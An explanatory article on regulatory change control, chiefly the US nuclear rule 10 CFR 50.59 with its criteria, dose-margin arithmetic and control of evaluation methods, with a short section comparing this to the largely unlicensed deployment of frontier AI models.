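# When deploying an AI system counts as an experiment that needs review

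## What does it mean to call a change to an approved technology an experiment?

Change control is the practice of checking a proposed change to a hazardous technology before making it, and of deciding who must check it. Nuclear power stations, chemical plants, medicines and medical devices are all subject to some version of it. Operators can usually make many changes on their own authority, but in most of these fields they must take certain others to a regulator first. Tests and experiments often fall under the same rules, because they too can put equipment or people into a situation that nobody has examined. "Experiment" can have an unexpected meaning here, since it can include work not done out of curiosity and exclude a good deal of measuring and data collection.

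The practice follows from how regulators give permission. A regulator cannot test a nuclear plant by causing an accident, so it relies on a safety analysis, which documents how the system works, what could go wrong and why the risk is acceptable. The operator of an American nuclear plant describes the equipment, works through events such as pipe breaks, fires, floods and power failures, and calculates whether three physical barriers would hold the radioactive material in: the metal cladding around the fuel, the closed circuit of the reactor coolant, and the containment. A company with permission to operate is called a licensee, and its permission applies to the plant as the analysis describes it.

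Nuclear plants change so often that a regulator that had to approve every change would have time for little else. Parts wear out, manufacturers stop making them, and engineers find better procedures. In 2015, staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator of nuclear safety, estimated that licensees make about 475 first checks of proposed changes per reactor each year, and that about 5 of these lead to a full written evaluation. They also estimated that, under the criteria of the change rule, 10 CFR 50.59, licensees have to submit about one application per site to the NRC every ten years. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59* (2016) gives these estimates. At a site with a single reactor, they amount to one application for about 4,750 checks.

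Requiring review can also make a plant less safe. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000), licensees had dropped some beneficial changes after finding that they would need a licence amendment. The institute is the industry's trade association, was arguing in its members' interest and did not count the lost improvements, but it is plausible that operators would keep an old part if installing a better one required a long application. However, an operator free to change anything without review could make a series of individually reasonable changes until the safety analysis behind its licence no longer described the plant.

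### One pump, three outcomes

Suppose a nuclear plant has a pump that forces cooling water into the reactor if a pipe breaks. The safety analysis assumes that the pump delivers 100 litres a second within 30 seconds of the alarm. After twenty years, the pump has worn out.

The operator may buy the same model again. American practice treats this as maintenance because it restores the equipment to its original design, so the change rule does not apply. If the maker has discontinued that model, the operator may find another with the same flow, starting time and resistance to earthquakes. Engineers then carry out a screening, a quick first check of whether a proposed change could affect safety. They note that the new pump is equivalent in every respect that the analysis relies on, and they install it. The Nuclear Energy Institute's guide gives a similar example, in which a licensee replaces the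 bolts on a disk that must burst at a set pressure. The new bolts are made of a different material and have fewer threads, but they are just as strong, so no evaluation is needed.

Now suppose the only pump on the market has a motor with a slightly worse record of starting on demand. The analysis relies on that motor, so this time the screening leads to a written evaluation against the criteria in the rule. The engineers find that the difference is too small to distinguish from noise in the failure data. They write down their reasons, install the pump and report the change to the NRC afterwards in a summary due at least every two years.

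A more ambitious plan would need prior approval, meaning the regulator's consent before the change. The operator wants to fit digital controls to both the pump and its backup, with the same software on each. A single fault could then stop both pumps at once, and the safety analysis contains no such event. The operator must get approval even if its engineers believe, with good reason, that the fault is extremely unlikely and that the plant could cope with it.

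Suppose instead that the operator keeps the old pump but wants to run it for one night at a flow well above anything in the analysis. Nobody replaces a part, and by morning the plant is as it was. Under the American rule this is still a test or experiment, because the operator would be using equipment outside the analysed bounds, the range of conditions and uses that the safety analysis covers. It goes through the same sorting as a new pump, with the same possible outcomes, whether the engineers want to learn how the pump behaves at high flow or just need the water. A team that fixes sensors to the outside of the pump and collects data for a year is doing research, but if the sensors do not disturb the pump, the work passes the screening and needs no evaluation.

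Other regimes treat the same pump differently. In American chemical plants, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification. Before any other change, the employer must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, the operating procedures, the time it needs and who must authorise it. The employer can then go ahead. The provision on managing change does not require a regulator's consent, so the third outcome for the pump does not arise.

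British nuclear regulation has more grades. *Licence Condition 22*, a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), covers any "modification or experiment" that may affect safety. A modification includes any replacement, even with an identical pump. An experiment is any test or non-routine activity outside commissioning and the regular programme of maintenance and testing. Of the guide's four categories, the top one usually needs ONR's prior approval, ONR is told about the second, and the third does not normally require its attention. A proposal in the fourth could not affect nuclear safety even if it were carried out badly. To choose a category, the licensee generally assumes that the work goes wrong and no safety system operates, and also considers how novel the proposal is. A British operator therefore thinks mostly about how much harm a botched pump replacement could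 do, while an American operator thinks about how far the new pump departs from the analysis, so they can disagree about which changes deserve the most attention.

### What the threshold decides

*Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (SECY-97-035), a 1997 paper by NRC staff for their commissioners, describes the rule as a threshold for deciding when the NRC must approve a change beforehand, "rather than a safety or acceptability test". On that description, the three outcomes are not grades of danger.

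A licensee must first determine that a change is safe, considering regulations, licence conditions, engineering codes and the size of the risk. It applies the threshold for NRC review only to changes it has already found safe. As the staff put it, "A change can be safe, but still require review by NRC." The digital controls in the example are such a change. The Nuclear Energy Institute describes the rule in nearly the same terms, which carries some weight because the staff and the industry disagreed about much else in it.

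The history of the rule supports this reading. In 1997 the staff held that a change needed approval if it was even uncertain whether it made an accident or a malfunction more likely. The pump with the slightly worse motor would have needed approval. In 1999 the commission revised the rule to allow minimal increases, so the operator could install the same pump without asking. The commission had changed its judgement about which changes deserved the regulator's attention, and it has wide latitude in making that judgement. In the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a July 2026 proposal that would revise the rule again, the commission claims "substantial discretion" to define which changes are significant enough to need an amendment.

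Still, the threshold for review and the safety judgement overlap. The staff quoted industry guidance from 1989 saying that the two steps are not independent, since the questions that trigger review (could this make an accident more likely, or worse, or create a new kind?) are also questions any engineer would ask about safety. A "yes" means that someone other than the operator must review the change, but it does not forbid it. If the answer is "no", the operator's own engineering is the only check before the change happens, though inspectors may look at the records later. The staff stressed the importance of first deciding whether an activity is a change, because if nobody sees it as one, nobody starts a review of its effects.

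### Substitutes for "well understood"

A simpler, common-sense rule is that a change is an experiment, and somebody else should review it, only if people do not understand well what it will do. Some philosophers of technology use the word in roughly this way. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel 2015) calls a technology experimental if people have so little experience of operating it that they cannot readily judge its benefits and risks from experience. Google Glass, a small computer worn like spectacles, was experimental in this sense, while a new bridge of a known design is not.

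Van de Poel concedes that the line is hard to draw. He gives the example of nuclear power, which after more than fifty years of use is no longer experimental in some respects. But its waste needs safe storage for up to 10,000 years, and fifty years of experience is very little by comparison. How much experience is enough depends on the technology and on which of its effects are of concern. An inspector could hardly enforce a rule based on this test, because two competent engineers might disagree in good faith about whether they understood the outcome.

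Legislators and regulators therefore rarely write "the outcome is well understood" into a rule. They pick something that an outsider can check, usually against a document. Four such substitutes recur:

- **Inside what was analysed.** The Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the text of the American nuclear rule, makes an activity a test or experiment when it takes equipment outside the analysed bounds or conflicts with the safety analysis.
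- **Inside the approved use.** Drug and device regulators look at whether a product stays within the purpose for which they approved it.
- **Planned in advance.** A manufacturer may make certain later changes without a new application if the regulator has already accepted a plan that lists them.
- **Not intended to produce knowledge.** Research-ethics rules apply to activities whose organisers set out to learn something of general value, and they mostly leave ordinary practice alone.

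Each of these substitutes for real understanding can be wrong. An operator can stay within the limits of an analysis that is mistaken. Doctors have decades of experience with some unapproved uses of medicines. A change on an agreed list may have an effect that the people who wrote the list did not foresee, and a company with no wish to learn anything may still release a product whose effects nobody can predict. The substitutes can also give conflicting results. Running the pump at high flow for a night is an experiment under the first, whatever the reason for it, but under the last it depends on why the engineers wanted to do it.

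### Deploying an AI model

Deployment means making an AI model available for use, whether to the public or only to the developer's own staff (internal deployment). An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Developers might measure how much help it gives with a dangerous biological procedure, or how well it breaks into a practice computer network. (The nearest equivalent in nuclear regulation is the method of evaluation, which is the calculation, model or test procedure used to show whether a plant meets a safety requirement. It is different from the written evaluation of a proposed change.) A safeguard is a measure that limits harm from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, running classifiers that detect misuse, monitoring what users do or restricting who gets access.

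Developers release most frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, without a licence. In the United States they can voluntarily submit a model to a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, before release. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) contrasts this with the treatment of cars, medicines and nuclear technology and argues for compulsory vetting. Several bills in Congress approach such vetting in different ways. The memo is advocacy, but it describes a case that shows what the current system lacks. On June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 worldwide, after another company had found a way around the model's safeguards. The government later lifted the restrictions but, by Sexton's account, never explained what changes had made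 the model safe.

A nuclear regulator in that position would have had an approved safety analysis to compare the altered model with. Without a licence, there is only whatever analysis the developer has chosen to write. A developer that replaces a misuse classifier can still screen and evaluate the change, much as the plant did with its pump. But for most frontier models, there is no regulator to approve the change beforehand, however far it departs from what the developer tested.

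## How does the US nuclear rule decide when a change, test or experiment needs approval?

10 CFR 50.59 sets out how a US nuclear licensee compares a proposal with its approved safety analysis. If screening shows that the proposal is a change, test or experiment, engineers evaluate it in writing against eight criteria. If it meets any of them, the licensee needs approval, in the form of a licence amendment, before going ahead.

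Anything that would alter the plant's technical specifications also needs a licence amendment, even if it looks harmless. These specifications are the part of the licence that sets operating limits, such as how long the plant may run with a pump out of service. The NRC reserves them for the matters most immediately important to public safety, so the eight criteria cover only the remaining matters.

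### What counts as a change

The Code of Federal Regulations now defines a change as a modification, addition or removal that affects a design function, the method of performing or controlling that function, or an evaluation showing that the equipment will do its job. The definition the NRC proposed in 1998 covered any modification, addition or removal, and licensees objected that they would have to write an evaluation for every trivial addition to the plant. In its 1999 notice revising the rule, the NRC added the word "affects" so that engineers could screen out proposals that by their nature could never meet any of the criteria.

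The definition is still wide enough to cover parts that the safety analysis doesn't mention. If the analysis describes a pump but not its bearings, anyone who fits different bearings has to consider whether the pump will still perform as described. A licensee can also make a change without physically altering the plant, because the "facility" in the rule includes the performance requirements and evaluations in the safety analysis. Otherwise a licensee could lower the required flow on paper and later install a weaker pump that met the new requirement.

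How long a change lasts and how it is installed also matter. Taking a component out of service for maintenance needs no evaluation under the rule, but the commission noted that a prolonged removal has the same effect as a permanent one. In their 1997 draft guidance, NRC staff pointed out that installing a modification can put valves and pumps into an arrangement that needs approval, even though the finished modification would not.

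A licensee must evaluate a change even when it makes the change to meet an NRC requirement. The NRC once required plants to be able to cope with a station blackout, the loss of their normal and emergency alternating-current power. A plant could comply by connecting an extra diesel generator, not built to safety standards, to the electrical lines that feed the safety equipment. The 1999 notice gives this as a case that the licensee must still evaluate, because the connection could make those lines more likely to fail. When the NRC set the requirement, it had not examined this way of meeting it.

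Licensees might also combine a harmful change with a helpful one and evaluate only their net effect. In its 1998 proposal to amend the Code of Federal Regulations, the commission would have let licensees evaluate two changes together if one made the other necessary, but not if they added the second to offset a first that would need approval by itself. A year later, the commission was less strict, saying that other revisions had relieved much of its concern and leaving the details to guidance.

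### Tests without curiosity

The NRC tried several definitions of tests and experiments before it reached one that doesn't depend on motive. A 1984 inspection manual referred to operations that the safety analysis did not describe and that could harm safety systems. The NRC staff's 1997 draft came closer to everyday usage, defining a test or experiment as a special procedure for a particular purpose or an operation performed to gather data. Under that definition, an inspector would have needed to know why engineers were carrying out a procedure or operation.

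A year later the commission observed that "test" has many meanings. The rule was aimed at tests such as trying out a new material or a new way of running the plant, rather than the routine tests that plants constantly run to confirm that equipment works, not all of which are listed in the safety analysis. In the 1999 notice the commission said it intended the rule to cover "tests that put the facility in a situation that has not previously been evaluated" and tests that could affect the ability of equipment to do its job. Licensees should evaluate both kinds before conducting them.

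The resulting definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers any activity in which someone uses or controls a structure, system or component outside the "reference bounds of the design bases", or in a way inconsistent with the safety analysis. The design bases are the functions a piece of equipment must perform and the ranges of values its designers chose for the quantities that govern it, such as pressure or flow. The definition no longer depends on whether the activity gathers data. It doesn't depend on scale either, so the same definition applies to a test of one valve and a test of the entire reactor.

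In defining a test or experiment, the commission chose the word "activity" over "condition" so that discovering a corroded pipe would not count as an experiment. It also changed the 1998 proposal, which would have covered any use that "cannot be shown to be within" the bounds, whereas the present text covers a use that is outside them. The commission described its revisions to the definition as minor, but under the proposed wording a licensee that did not know whether a test stayed within the bounds would have had to evaluate it. The present wording is less clear about that case.

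The eight criteria for changes also apply to tests that meet the definition, including tests done partway through a larger project. A licensee may install and test a new system before the NRC approves its use, as long as neither the installation nor the test itself needs approval. If the NRC then refuses, the licensee will have wasted the money it spent on installation and testing.

### The criteria

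A licensee must obtain an amendment before it does anything that would:

- (i) make an accident in the safety analysis more than minimally more frequent;
- (ii) make equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely to malfunction;
- (iii) more than minimally increase the radiation dose from an accident in the analysis;
- (iv) more than minimally increase the radiation dose from an equipment malfunction in the analysis;
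- (v) create the possibility of a different type of accident from any in the analysis;
- (vi) create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from any in the analysis;
- (vii) exceed or alter a numerical limit by which the analysis judges whether a barrier against the release of radioactive material will hold.

An eighth criterion covers departures from the methods of evaluation behind the safety analysis.

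The criteria on frequency and malfunction do not call for a calculation. In 1999 the commission replaced the word "probability" in the malfunction criterion with "likelihood" so that licensees would not think it expected numbers. For accidents, an increase counts as more than minimal only if engineers can discern it and attribute it to the change. Safety analyses sort events into broad classes, such as those expected about once a year and those not expected in the life of the plant. A change that moves an accident into a more frequent class needs approval. A change can also need approval when the accident stays in the same class, because the classes are so broad that an accident could become much more frequent within one.

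When assessing malfunctions, engineers mostly check whether the design's assumptions still hold. Replacing a motor-operated valve with an air-operated one is normally acceptable if the new valve meets the same quality and backup power requirements and introduces no type of failure that the analysis does not already cover. A change would need approval if it raised the stress in a pipe above the engineering code's limit or broke a commitment to keep two systems separate.

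Several licensees asked for a more definite standard and suggested using the NRC's existing numerical thresholds for increases in the estimated frequency of reactor core damage. The commission declined in 1999 because it had written those thresholds for changes that its staff would review, and because they included severe accidents beyond those that plants are designed for, which 10 CFR 50.59 does not cover. Without numbers, two careful engineers can disagree about whether an increase is minimal, and the licensee's engineer makes the initial judgment. The NRC's 2026 proposal would let licensees use quantitative risk results for criteria (i) and (ii).

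### From "may be increased" to "more than a minimal increase"

The rule dates from 1962, when the Atomic Energy Commission regulated reactors. A 1968 revision changed some of the criteria and added one about margins. Until 1974 a licensee could get approval through either a licence amendment or a separate "authorization". After that, a licence amendment was the only way to get approval.

Until 1999, a licensee needed approval if its proposal involved an "unreviewed safety question". Under the old text, which the 1999 notice reprints, a proposal involved such a question if the probability or consequences of an analysed accident or malfunction "may be increased", if the possibility of a different type of accident or malfunction "may be created", or if the margin of safety behind a technical specification "is reduced".

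The term "unreviewed safety question" itself misled some licensees. They reasoned that a change they had found to be safe could not involve a safety question, so they did not need to ask anyone about it. The commission replaced the term with a plain reference to the need for a licence amendment.

The word "may" was harder to deal with. Because the staff treated mere uncertainty as grounds for requiring approval, licensees had to prove that an increase was impossible, even when nobody had reason to expect one. The industry's own guidance was less strict and did not count an increase too small to discern. In its 1998 proposal, the commission accepted the staff's reading of the existing words but agreed with the industry on what standard would be reasonable, so it proposed new wording.

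Its main argument was about burden. Strict readings of the old text, it wrote in the 1999 notice, had placed a "significant burden to the industry with no clear safety benefits". It also had reasons for thinking that small increases were harmless:

- The limits that matter most are in the technical specifications, which a licensee cannot alter without approval anyway.
- When the NRC first licensed these plants, it sorted accidents into rough classes of frequency. For equipment, it generally assumed that a part would fail and checked whether the plant could cope, without estimating how likely the failure was. A slight increase in likelihood could not have affected a decision made in that way.
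- The limits on radiation dose already contain a good deal of caution.

The commission also cited thirty years of experience with the rule and what it had learned from probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often chains of failures will lead to an accident.

The point about licensing can also be used to argue against allowing slight increases. If nobody estimated how likely a failure was when the plant was licensed, there is no starting figure from which to measure later increases. A slight increase would not have changed the original decision, but the same is true of each slight increase that follows.

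The commission heard much more from those who bore the cost of review than from anyone the review might protect. Of the 60 organisations and individuals that commented on the proposal, 35 were utilities with power reactors and 6 were private individuals, and 40 endorsed the Nuclear Energy Institute's submission. The complaint may still be right, since proving a negative was plausibly expensive and rarely taught anyone anything.

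The new wording relaxed the rule in two ways. First, a licensee may now accept a small increase in a known risk. Second, uncertainty about whether a change would create a new type of accident is no longer enough to require review. Under the old text, an engineer who could not tell had to send the change to the regulator. The new text says "would create", so the licensee needs an amendment only if it can reasonably conclude that the change creates the possibility of such an accident, though it must still have satisfied itself that the change is safe. This second relaxation hardly matters for a routine replacement, but for something that nobody has tried before, it may matter more than the allowance for small increases.

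The commission wanted "minimal" increases to stay substantially below a "significant" increase in the probability or consequences of an accident, which another section of the regulations covers. A minimal increase needs no application, but a larger one does. If the increase is significant and someone has obtained a public hearing on the amendment, the NRC must complete the hearing before it issues the amendment.

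### Ten per cent of what is left

The commission put a number on "minimal" only for radiation doses. It considered three schemes in the 1998 proposal. The first would have let each change add a flat half a rem (a unit of radiation dose). The second would have let a change add 10, 5 or 1 per cent of the dose limit, with the share falling as the calculated dose approached the limit. The third let each change use up a tenth of the remaining margin below the limit, and most commenters preferred it. Some wanted a fifth, or no review at all until a dose reached the limit. The commission replied that increases would not be minimal if a licensee could go all the way to the limit without asking.

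Under the test as adopted, a change made without approval may add at most 0.1 × (*L* − *D*) to the dose from an accident, where *D* is the dose the analysis now gives and *L* is the limit in the regulations. For some accidents, the NRC's Standard Review Plan, a manual for its own reviewers, also gives a guideline value below the legal limit, and the new dose may not exceed that either.

In one example from the 1999 notice, a licensee calculates that a fuel-handling accident would give a person at the edge of the plant's exclusion area a thyroid dose of 50 rem. A proposed change would raise that dose to 70 rem. The limit is 300 rem, which leaves a margin of 250 rem, and the change may raise the dose by a tenth of that margin, or 25 rem. The increase is only 20 rem, and the new dose is below the guideline value of 75 rem for this accident, so on this criterion the licensee can go ahead without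 approval.

In another case the same accident starts at 25 rem and would rise to 65. The remaining margin is 275 rem and a tenth of that is 27.5, but the increase is 40. The licensee needs approval, even though 65 rem is below both the guideline value and the 70 rem that the other plant may reach without approval. The commission had accepted an analysis with a dose of 25 rem for this plant and one with 50 for the other, and the test measures how far each plant has moved from its accepted analysis, not which plant is more dangerous.

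The allowance shrinks near a limit. Control room operators may receive no more than 5 rem to the whole body in an accident. If the calculated dose is 4 rem, a change may add only 0.1 rem without approval, so a new ventilation arrangement that raises the dose to 4.5 rem needs approval. Some plants were licensed with calculated doses already above a guideline value. The commission allowed these plants increases of about 0.1 rem, which it considered too small to distinguish from error in the calculation. A plant at 77 rem, against a guideline of 75, may go to 77.1 without approval but not to 77.2.

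Some commenters noticed that a licensee that improves its plant also lowers the figure from which the next increase is measured. A plant with a calculated dose of 50 rem may go up to 55 without approval. If it first makes an improvement that lowers the dose to 25, it may then go back up only to 52.5, and a later change that took the dose to 55 would need approval. This gives licensees a reason to leave calculated doses high, though the effect is probably small in practice.

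### Many small changes

Each allowance is a tenth of the remaining margin between the dose and the limit, so a series of changes can bring the dose much closer to the limit but not past it. Licensees must evaluate each new proposal against the safety analysis as it stands after earlier changes, so any earlier increase is included in the starting point.

The commission confirmed that a plant at 25 rem with a limit of 300, like the one above, could go to 52.5 rem in one change if no lower guideline value applies to the accident. After *n* changes that each use the full allowance, the plant has 0.9ⁿ of its original margin.

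| Changes, each using the full allowance | Calculated dose (rem) | Share of original margin used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 0% |
| 1 | 52.5 | 10% |
| 2 | 77.3 | 19% |
| 5 | 137.6 | 41% |
| 10 | 204.1 | 65% |
| 20 | 266.6 | 88% |

Ten changes, each using a tenth of the remaining margin, use up 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, of the original margin. The calculated dose is then roughly eight times what it was, and the licensee has never needed approval under the dose criteria. Two unrelated changes, made years apart, could raise the dose from 25 to 65 rem without approval, although a single change of that size would have needed it.

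This example is hypothetical. Most real changes do not affect calculated doses, some reduce them, and a change would use exactly its full allowance only by coincidence. A guideline value also stops the increases early. With a guideline of 75 rem, the same plant would reach that value during its second change.

In 1998 the commission wrote that it was concerned about the cumulative effect of minimal increases. It proposed that licensees describe how each change affected probabilities, consequences and margins whenever they updated the safety analysis. Many commenters called this burdensome and unnecessary. Some added that they would have to put numbers on increases in probability that they had judged only in words. The commission agreed that the requirement would be burdensome and dropped the proposal.

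The loss was tolerable for doses, because licensees still have to keep the safety analysis up to date, and a reader who compares an old version with a new one can see that 25 has become 204. For frequencies and likelihoods, if an engineer has judged ten successive changes to be "no more than minimal" without a figure for any of them, there is nothing to add up. The commenters' objection described the work accurately, which was also a good reason to worry.

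### Limits in place of margins

Criterion (vii) replaced the old test of whether a change reduced the "margin of safety". The rule had never defined that phrase, and the NRC and its licensees had argued about it for years. A plant has margins in many places, including cautious assumptions about starting conditions, allowances for instrument drift, duplicate equipment, and the gap between an accepted limit and the point at which something would actually break. The commission did not want to review changes to all of them.

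The commission considered controlling all the inputs to the analyses behind the technical specifications, but this would have given each input nearly the force of a technical specification. It also considered having no criterion on margins, but decided that the remaining criteria were too uncertain to rely on alone. In its 1999 notice, it settled on the limits that protect the barriers, such as a maximum pressure for the containment. The Nuclear Energy Institute had suggested something close to this, but the commission made clear that licensees must also trace the indirect effects of changes to supporting systems.

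One of its examples concerns pumps that supply water to the steam generators after an accident. The safety analysis gives their flow as 700 gallons a minute, but tests show that the pumps have weakened and can deliver only 500. The licensee repeats its accident calculations by the same method, finds that 500 is enough to keep every barrier within its limits, and decides to keep the pumps and correct the figure in the safety analysis. The licensee must write an evaluation but does not need a license amendment.

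A licensee in this position has given up 200 gallons a minute of spare capacity without seeking approval. If the loss had increased the radiation dose instead, the licensee could have used only a tenth of the remaining margin without approval. For the barriers, it can use all of the margin up to the limit, as long as no other criterion applies. The commission thought this acceptable because the limit is already set well short of the point of failure.

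The rule is stricter about this limit than about doses, because exceeding it by even a small amount needs approval. Changing the limit also needs approval, even to make it more cautious, because the commission regarded any such change as fundamentally altering the design. In another of the examples, a licensee finds a mistake in its calculation of metal fatigue in the reactor's cooling pipes, and the corrected result exceeds the accepted value. The licensee cannot adopt a higher value without approval, even though the pipes themselves have not changed.

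### Accidents that the analysis does not contain

Criteria (i) to (iv) compare a new figure or judgement with an old one, so they work only for accidents already in the safety analysis. A new accident has no earlier frequency that could rise and no earlier dose from which to calculate a tenth of the margin. A licensee could correctly answer "no increase" to all four criteria because none of the accidents in the analysis had become worse, even if the change made a new accident possible. Criterion (v) therefore covers accidents that the analysis leaves out.

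Another reason to treat novelty separately is that engineers chose a plant's safety equipment to deal with particular accidents, grouped by their effect on the plant. One group of events raises the pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit, for example, and the analysis covers the worst of them. If a change creates an event outside all of the groups, nobody has checked that any of the equipment would help. The event might be mild, but somebody would have to analyse it to find out.

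For this reason the criterion makes no exception for minimal novelty. But the commission meant it to cover only accidents as likely and as serious as those that plants are designed to withstand, so a licensee may disregard one that would require several independent failures at once. A new cause of a familiar accident does not count as a new type of accident, although it may fall under criterion (i) by making the familiar one more frequent.

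This threshold requires a difficult judgement from the licensee. To set a new accident aside, its engineers must conclude that the accident is too unlikely or too minor to count, even though the analysis does not cover it. They can probably do this if the plant has a long record with similar equipment, but their judgement is least reliable for the most unusual changes.

For equipment malfunctions, the commission chose a different test. Criterion (vi) covers malfunctions "with a different result", whereas the old text covered those "of a different type". According to the 1998 proposal, when NRC reviewers licensed a plant, they usually assumed that a component failed and examined the consequences, with little interest in the cause. If a new valve can stick for a new reason, but the analysis already covers a stuck valve, the reviewers have in effect considered that malfunction.

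The argument fails if a new cause can also have new effects. Safety equipment often comes in separate parallel sets, so that one failure disables only one of them. If a licensee connects two independent sets, the analysis may no longer cover the worst result of a single fault. Shared software can also let one fault disable both sets, which is why the digital controls that could stop both cooling pumps at once need approval. The commission warned that a licensee replacing older controls with digital ones could not simply say that the analysis already assumed the whole system would fail. The licensee would need some assurance that operators could detect the new kind of failure and that it would not spread to other equipment.

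One commenter wanted the same treatment for accidents, so that a new accident would need approval only if it led to a different result. The commission refused because the regulations on hearings also refer to new or different kinds of accident. A better reason than this legal one emerged later. The industry's guidance described accidents of a different type as credible accidents that the analysed accidents did not "bound", meaning that no analysed accident was at least as severe. Read literally, this would allow a licensee to dismiss an entirely new accident because an unrelated one was worse.

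The NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59 "Changes, Tests, and Experiments"* (2019) rejected that reading. An analysis of a break in a large pipe can stand in for a break in a smaller pipe in the same area, because the two events are related and the larger break is worse. It cannot stand in for an event that affects the plant in a different way. According to the NRC, a new accident is of a different type if it is distinct from those in the analysis but similar to them in frequency and significance. A licensee cannot use the accident types already in its analysis to judge the effects of such an accident, even if it expects the new accident to do less harm.

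## Why does nuclear regulation treat a new method of evaluation as a change?

Seven of the eight criteria in 10 CFR 50.59 concern a proposal's effects on the plant, while criterion (viii) covers the calculations that show the plant to be safe. A licensee needs approval for any "departure from a method of evaluation" if the safety analysis describes and relies on that method. An engineer who replaces one computer program with another may therefore need a licence amendment even if the plant itself does not change.

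Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a licensee departs from a method of evaluation if it changes any element of the method, unless the results are "conservative or essentially the same". It also departs if it switches to another method, unless the NRC has approved that method for the intended application. A licensee that switches without that approval must apply to the NRC even if the old and new results closely agree.

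### Revising the analysis first

In its 1999 notice, the commission gave the same reason for controlling methods of evaluation as for controlling performance requirements such as a pump's flow. Otherwise, a licensee could revise its analysis first and then make a physical change without the approval that the change would have needed under the old analysis.

Suppose the pressure in the containment must not exceed 60 pounds per square inch in an accident, and the licensee wants to install equipment that would release more heat there. The licensee has an old method of calculating the peak pressure and a newer one, which assumes that more steam condenses on the cold walls. The figures here are invented.

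| Calculated peak pressure (limit 60) | Plant as it is | Plant with the new equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 54 | 63 |
| New method | 47 | 56 |

The pressure calculated with the old method exceeds the limit once the equipment is installed, so the licensee needs approval under criterion (vii), which protects the limits on the barriers. The pressure calculated with the new method stays within the limit, even though the equipment and the building are the same. If the licensee could adopt the new method without NRC review, it could then install the equipment without review too.

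The new method may well be better, and the true peak may be 56, but the NRC accepted the plant based on the old calculation, including its cautious assumptions. The commission wanted to preserve both the margin built into the limits and the margin created by cautious assumptions in the methods licensees use to show they meet those limits. Licensees are already allowed to go right up to a limit, so the limit would restrain them much less if they could also choose how to calculate their distance from it. The commission called control of methods "essential", especially because it was relaxing the other criteria at the same time.

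Five commenters thought the control on methods was unnecessary because the limits were conservative enough. They wanted licensees to be free to use methods that the NRC accepted in its Standard Review Plan or through other processes. The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted to control methods through guidance, but the commission did not think guidance was rigorous enough to produce uniform practice. The commission also considered requiring analyses to meet "applicable standards" but rejected the phrase as too vague. It could not rely on the other seven criteria either, because a new way of calculating a pressure does not make accidents more frequent or pumps less reliable.

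### Why "conservative" means closer to the limit

Engineers can find out whether two methods give essentially the same results by benchmarking, which means running both on the same problem. Both runs must use the same plant conditions. In the table, that means comparing figures within a column. For the plant as it is, the old method gives 54 and the new one gives 47, and the difference of 7 is due entirely to the method. The difference between the figures in a row is the effect of the equipment, which is 9 by either method.

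An engineer who compared the old method's figure for the existing plant (54) with the new method's figure for the altered plant (56) would conclude that the equipment adds only 2. NRC staff ruled out such comparisons in 1997, according to the NRC's 2026 proposal. A licensee who evaluates a change by a new method must use a valid one, such as one the NRC has already approved, and apply it to both the existing plant and the altered plant.

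Under the rule, a new result is conservative if it is closer to the limit than the old one. "Conservative" describes the method, so the word applies even though a pressure near the limit looks worse for the plant. A method that gave 57 instead of 54 would leave less room for later changes, so a licensee would gain no freedom by adopting it and may do so without asking. A method that gave 47 would show more room for later changes than the old one did, so it needs review. The criterion therefore requires review of a more accurate method whenever the old one was too pessimistic, but not of a cruder method that exaggerates the danger.

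The commission allowed small changes in the other direction. A new result that is slightly further from the limit still counts as essentially the same if the difference is within the margin of error needed for that type of analysis. Routine variation in the analysis must explain the difference, and the difference must not determine whether the plant meets any limit. A fall from 54 to 53.8 would probably qualify.

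### What belongs to the method

The 1999 notice separates methods from inputs because licensees could otherwise easily evade the criterion by describing a new method as new data. A method is the framework of a calculation, including its mathematical models, physical constants, programmed assumptions, statistics and allowances for uncertainty. An input is a value that comes directly from the plant, such as a flow rate, a temperature or the time a system takes to respond. Licensees evaluate changes to inputs under the other seven criteria.

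If a licensee replaces an instrument with a less accurate one, the larger error is an input to the calculation, because it is a property of the plant. If the licensee keeps the instrument but stops allowing for its error in the calculation, it has changed the method. The calculated result then moves further from the limit, so the licensee needs approval.

Another example is damping, which represents how quickly a shaking pipe loses energy in an earthquake. A licensee that raises the assumed value from 0.5 to 2 per cent will calculate lower stresses, so it needs approval from the NRC. But if the NRC has already approved a different method of seismic analysis that uses 2 per cent together with certain other assumptions, the licensee may use that value without new approval, provided it adopts the other assumptions too.

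A licensee may also adopt another supplier's method without asking the NRC, if the NRC has already approved that method for the same type of reactor and analysis and the licensee follows all the conditions on its use. The licensee may then use the method to evaluate later changes to the plant.

The criterion applies once the licensee relies on the new method to show that the plant meets its requirements. Engineers can still try out alternatives, or run sensitivity studies to see how much a result depends on an assumption, without triggering the criterion.

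### The steam generators at San Onofre

The criterion came under scrutiny after equipment failed at San Onofre, a nuclear plant in San Diego County, California. Southern California Edison ran two reactors there, Units 2 and 3, each with two steam generators. In a steam generator, hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of tubes and boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbines. The tubes also help keep radioactive material from escaping. The original generators had begun to degrade, so in 2004 Edison hired Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to build four replacements. Edison expected the project to cost about $680 million.

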